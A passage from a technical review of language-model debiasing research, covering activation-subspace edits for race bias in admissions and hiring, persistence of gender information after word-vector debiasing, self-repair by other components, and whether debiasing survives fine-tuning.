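On the prompts used to find the subspace, the edit reduced bias by 57.5% for admissions and 37.9% for hiring. The admissions subspace also worked well for hiring. On the bulleted list, bias appeared to fall by two thirds, but only because the model's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%.

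The two prompts differed in more than layout, although Nguyen and Tan describe the change to a bulleted list as seemingly innocuous. The version in ordinary sentences told the model to be very selective and gave the university's acceptance rate as 1%, while the bulleted version told it to consider carefully and gave a rate of 20%. The poor transfer may therefore be due more to the instructions than to the layout.

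The researchers also count the test with stated race as a failure, because replacing the entire hidden state with its average reduced bias about as much as the subspace edit did. That comparison seems too strict, since averaging the entire hidden state also removes information about the applicant's qualifications. The subspace edit reduced bias by 78%, and much of the rise in acceptances came from White applicants, whose acceptance rate rose from 19% to 69%.

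The results for Llama were worse. Bias fell by 32.5% in admissions but rose from 26.8 to 37.8 in hiring, and averaging the admissions subspace made the model accept every job applicant. Zeroing the subspace instead of averaging it was also unreliable. In Gemma, it reduced admissions bias by 81% but made the model reject every job applicant, which gives a perfect bias score of 0.

#### Why the midpoint edit may transfer better

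Karvonen and Marks used short, synthetic scenarios to find directions, and setting these to a midpoint also reduced bias on real résumés. The midpoint probably isn't the main reason the method carried over, because Nguyen and Tan's average over all races is a similar neutral value. Several other differences between the studies could matter more.

The most important difference may be how much of the activation each method changes. Karvonen and Marks used one direction per attribute, calculated from the difference between group averages. Nguyen and Tan used a 500-dimensional subspace, found by searching for whatever changed the model's decision. At the last token, such a subspace could easily include prompt-specific information about qualifications or the decision itself, which averaging would then remove along with information about race.

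The source prompts also differed. Nguyen and Tan used one template for each subspace, while Karvonen and Marks used a synthetic dataset with 116 scenario templates. Averaging over many scenarios tends to cancel out features specific to one wording.

Karvonen and Marks also edited every token in every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token in one layer, so later attention heads could still collect information about race from the applicant's name. Model size may have helped too, as Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. A direct test would apply the midpoint edit to Nguyen and Tan's models and prompts.

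Permanent edits can also transfer poorly. Chand and colleagues adapted BiasEdit to StereoSet items in which the stereotype appears in a separate sentence. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of experiments, the best result of the four methods, but its effects also varied the most. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that further training on text with gendered words swapped also works well for some datasets and kinds of bias but poorly for others.

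### Gender information that survives an edit

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender can remain easy to recover from word vectors after debiasing. They tested two methods. One sets the position of gender-neutral words along a gender direction to zero. The other trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single entry, which users can then discard.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without giving it gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original associations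 of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

Geometry explains much of this. The squared distance between two word vectors a and b is

(a·u − b·u)² + squared distance in all other directions

where u is the gender direction. Zeroing the direction removes only the first term. "Nurse" and "receptionist" have similar positions along u, so this term is already small and the words stay about as close as before. A résumé classifier could therefore still learn to treat stereotypically female words alike, even if none of them is closer to "she" than to "he".

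Some of the remaining clustering may reflect topic rather than prejudice. The female-associated words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", while the male-associated ones included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate many of these words by topic, such as clothing, family or sport. The result shows that gender can still be recovered, but a particular model may not use it.

Balanced answers also do not always show what a model represents internally. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reason step by step before answering questions about gender. This raised Mistral 7B's share of "can't tell" answers on BBQ from 64.5% to 94.8%, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's share on StereoSet from 78.4% to 69.0%.

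Pearman and colleagues conclude that bias remains in the hidden states, because classifiers could usually predict from them whether the model would choose a stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or "can't tell" answer. This is weak evidence of hidden bias, since a model computes its answer from its hidden states and the answer should be predictable from them. A better test would look only at "can't tell" answers and check whether the hidden states still favour the stereotype.

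### Compensation by other components

Other components can make up for a removed one without further training. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for many individual attention heads, particularly in later layers, but the compensation was only partial.

Suppose a head raises the score of "she" relative to "he" by 2. If removing it lowers the score difference by only 1.5, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.5. This could happen in at least three ways:

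- A backup component that was previously inactive starts to promote "she".
- A later component that was subtracting 0.5 in response to the head stops doing so.
- The model rescales the hidden state, which changes the size of the remaining contributions.

Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second explanation in the cases they studied, where the opposing components were already active in the unedited model. The explanation matters for debiasing because a backup component may need its own edit, whereas a component that stops opposing the head doesn't carry a second copy of the gender information. Rescaling may explain why even heads in the last layer showed compensation, although no later attention or feed-forward layer could respond to their removal.

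None of these experiments measured gender bias, so it is unclear how much compensation weakens a gender edit. Researchers can check for compensation by repeating the search on the edited model. A component whose indirect effect has risen sharply may be acting as a backup.

### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular task. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) examined whether debiasing survives this. The researchers debiased BERT and GPT-2 small either by training on text with gendered words swapped or by randomly switching off more activations during training. Neither method uses neutral values. They then fine-tuned the models on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and RtGender, to detect toxic language.

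The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotype on CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal is 50%.

| Model and debiasing method | Before fine-tuning | After Jigsaw | After RtGender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 57.3% | 51.9% | 56.1% |
| BERT, swapped words | 55.3% | 42.4% | 47.7% |
| BERT, random switching-off | 55.7% | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2, none | 56.9% | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-2, swapped words | 55.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
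| GPT-2, random switching-off | 57.6% | 52.7% | 47.3% |

Jeoung and Diesner conclude that the debiasing was robust and even became stronger. But the scores also fell in models that had never been debiased, so the fine-tuning probably caused much of the change. Training a model to classify comments doesn't require it to keep predicting words well, and a model that has lost this ability tends to score near 50%.

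Jeoung and Diesner's causal analysis supports the same conclusion. The total effect of replacing a profession with "man" or "woman" fell from 2.87 to 0.12 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw, without any debiasing. Because the total effect depends on how the model responds to factual gender, a value near zero suggests that "The woman said that" no longer makes "she" much more likely than "The engineer said that" does. Jeoung and Diesner instead interpret the drop as a reduction in gender bias.

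A second bias test, SEAT, gave conflicting results. It measures whether a model represents sentences with male names as closer to one topic, such as career, and sentences with female names as closer to another, such as family. An effect size of 0 means no difference. After fine-tuning on RtGender, the effect size on one career and family test rose from 0.79 to 1.96 for BERT debiased with swapped words, and fell from 0.93 to −0.27 for BERT without debiasing. By this measure, the debiased model ended up far more biased than the ordinary one, although several of GPT-2's SEAT scores moved in the other direction.

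Other evidence suggests that bias can return after further training. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) warn in *RobustDebias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in models like BERT. Retraining a profession classifier also undid much of LEACE's reduction in gender bias.

Whether a neutral-value edit lasts through fine-tuning probably depends on how developers apply it. If they set a neuron's output weights to zero and then fine-tune all the weights, training can make those weights non-zero again. If they hold the neuron's activation constant throughout fine-tuning, that neuron can't carry gender information, but training can still change other components so that they carry it.

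Fine-tuning can also change which components matter. The three most influential attention heads in Jeoung and Diesner's ordinary GPT-2 were in layer 0, but after fine-tuning on Jigsaw the top three were in layer 10. The list of heads and their average activations from the original model may therefore be out of date. Developers who fine-tune an edited model should probably repeat the search, recalculate the neutral values and test for bias again.
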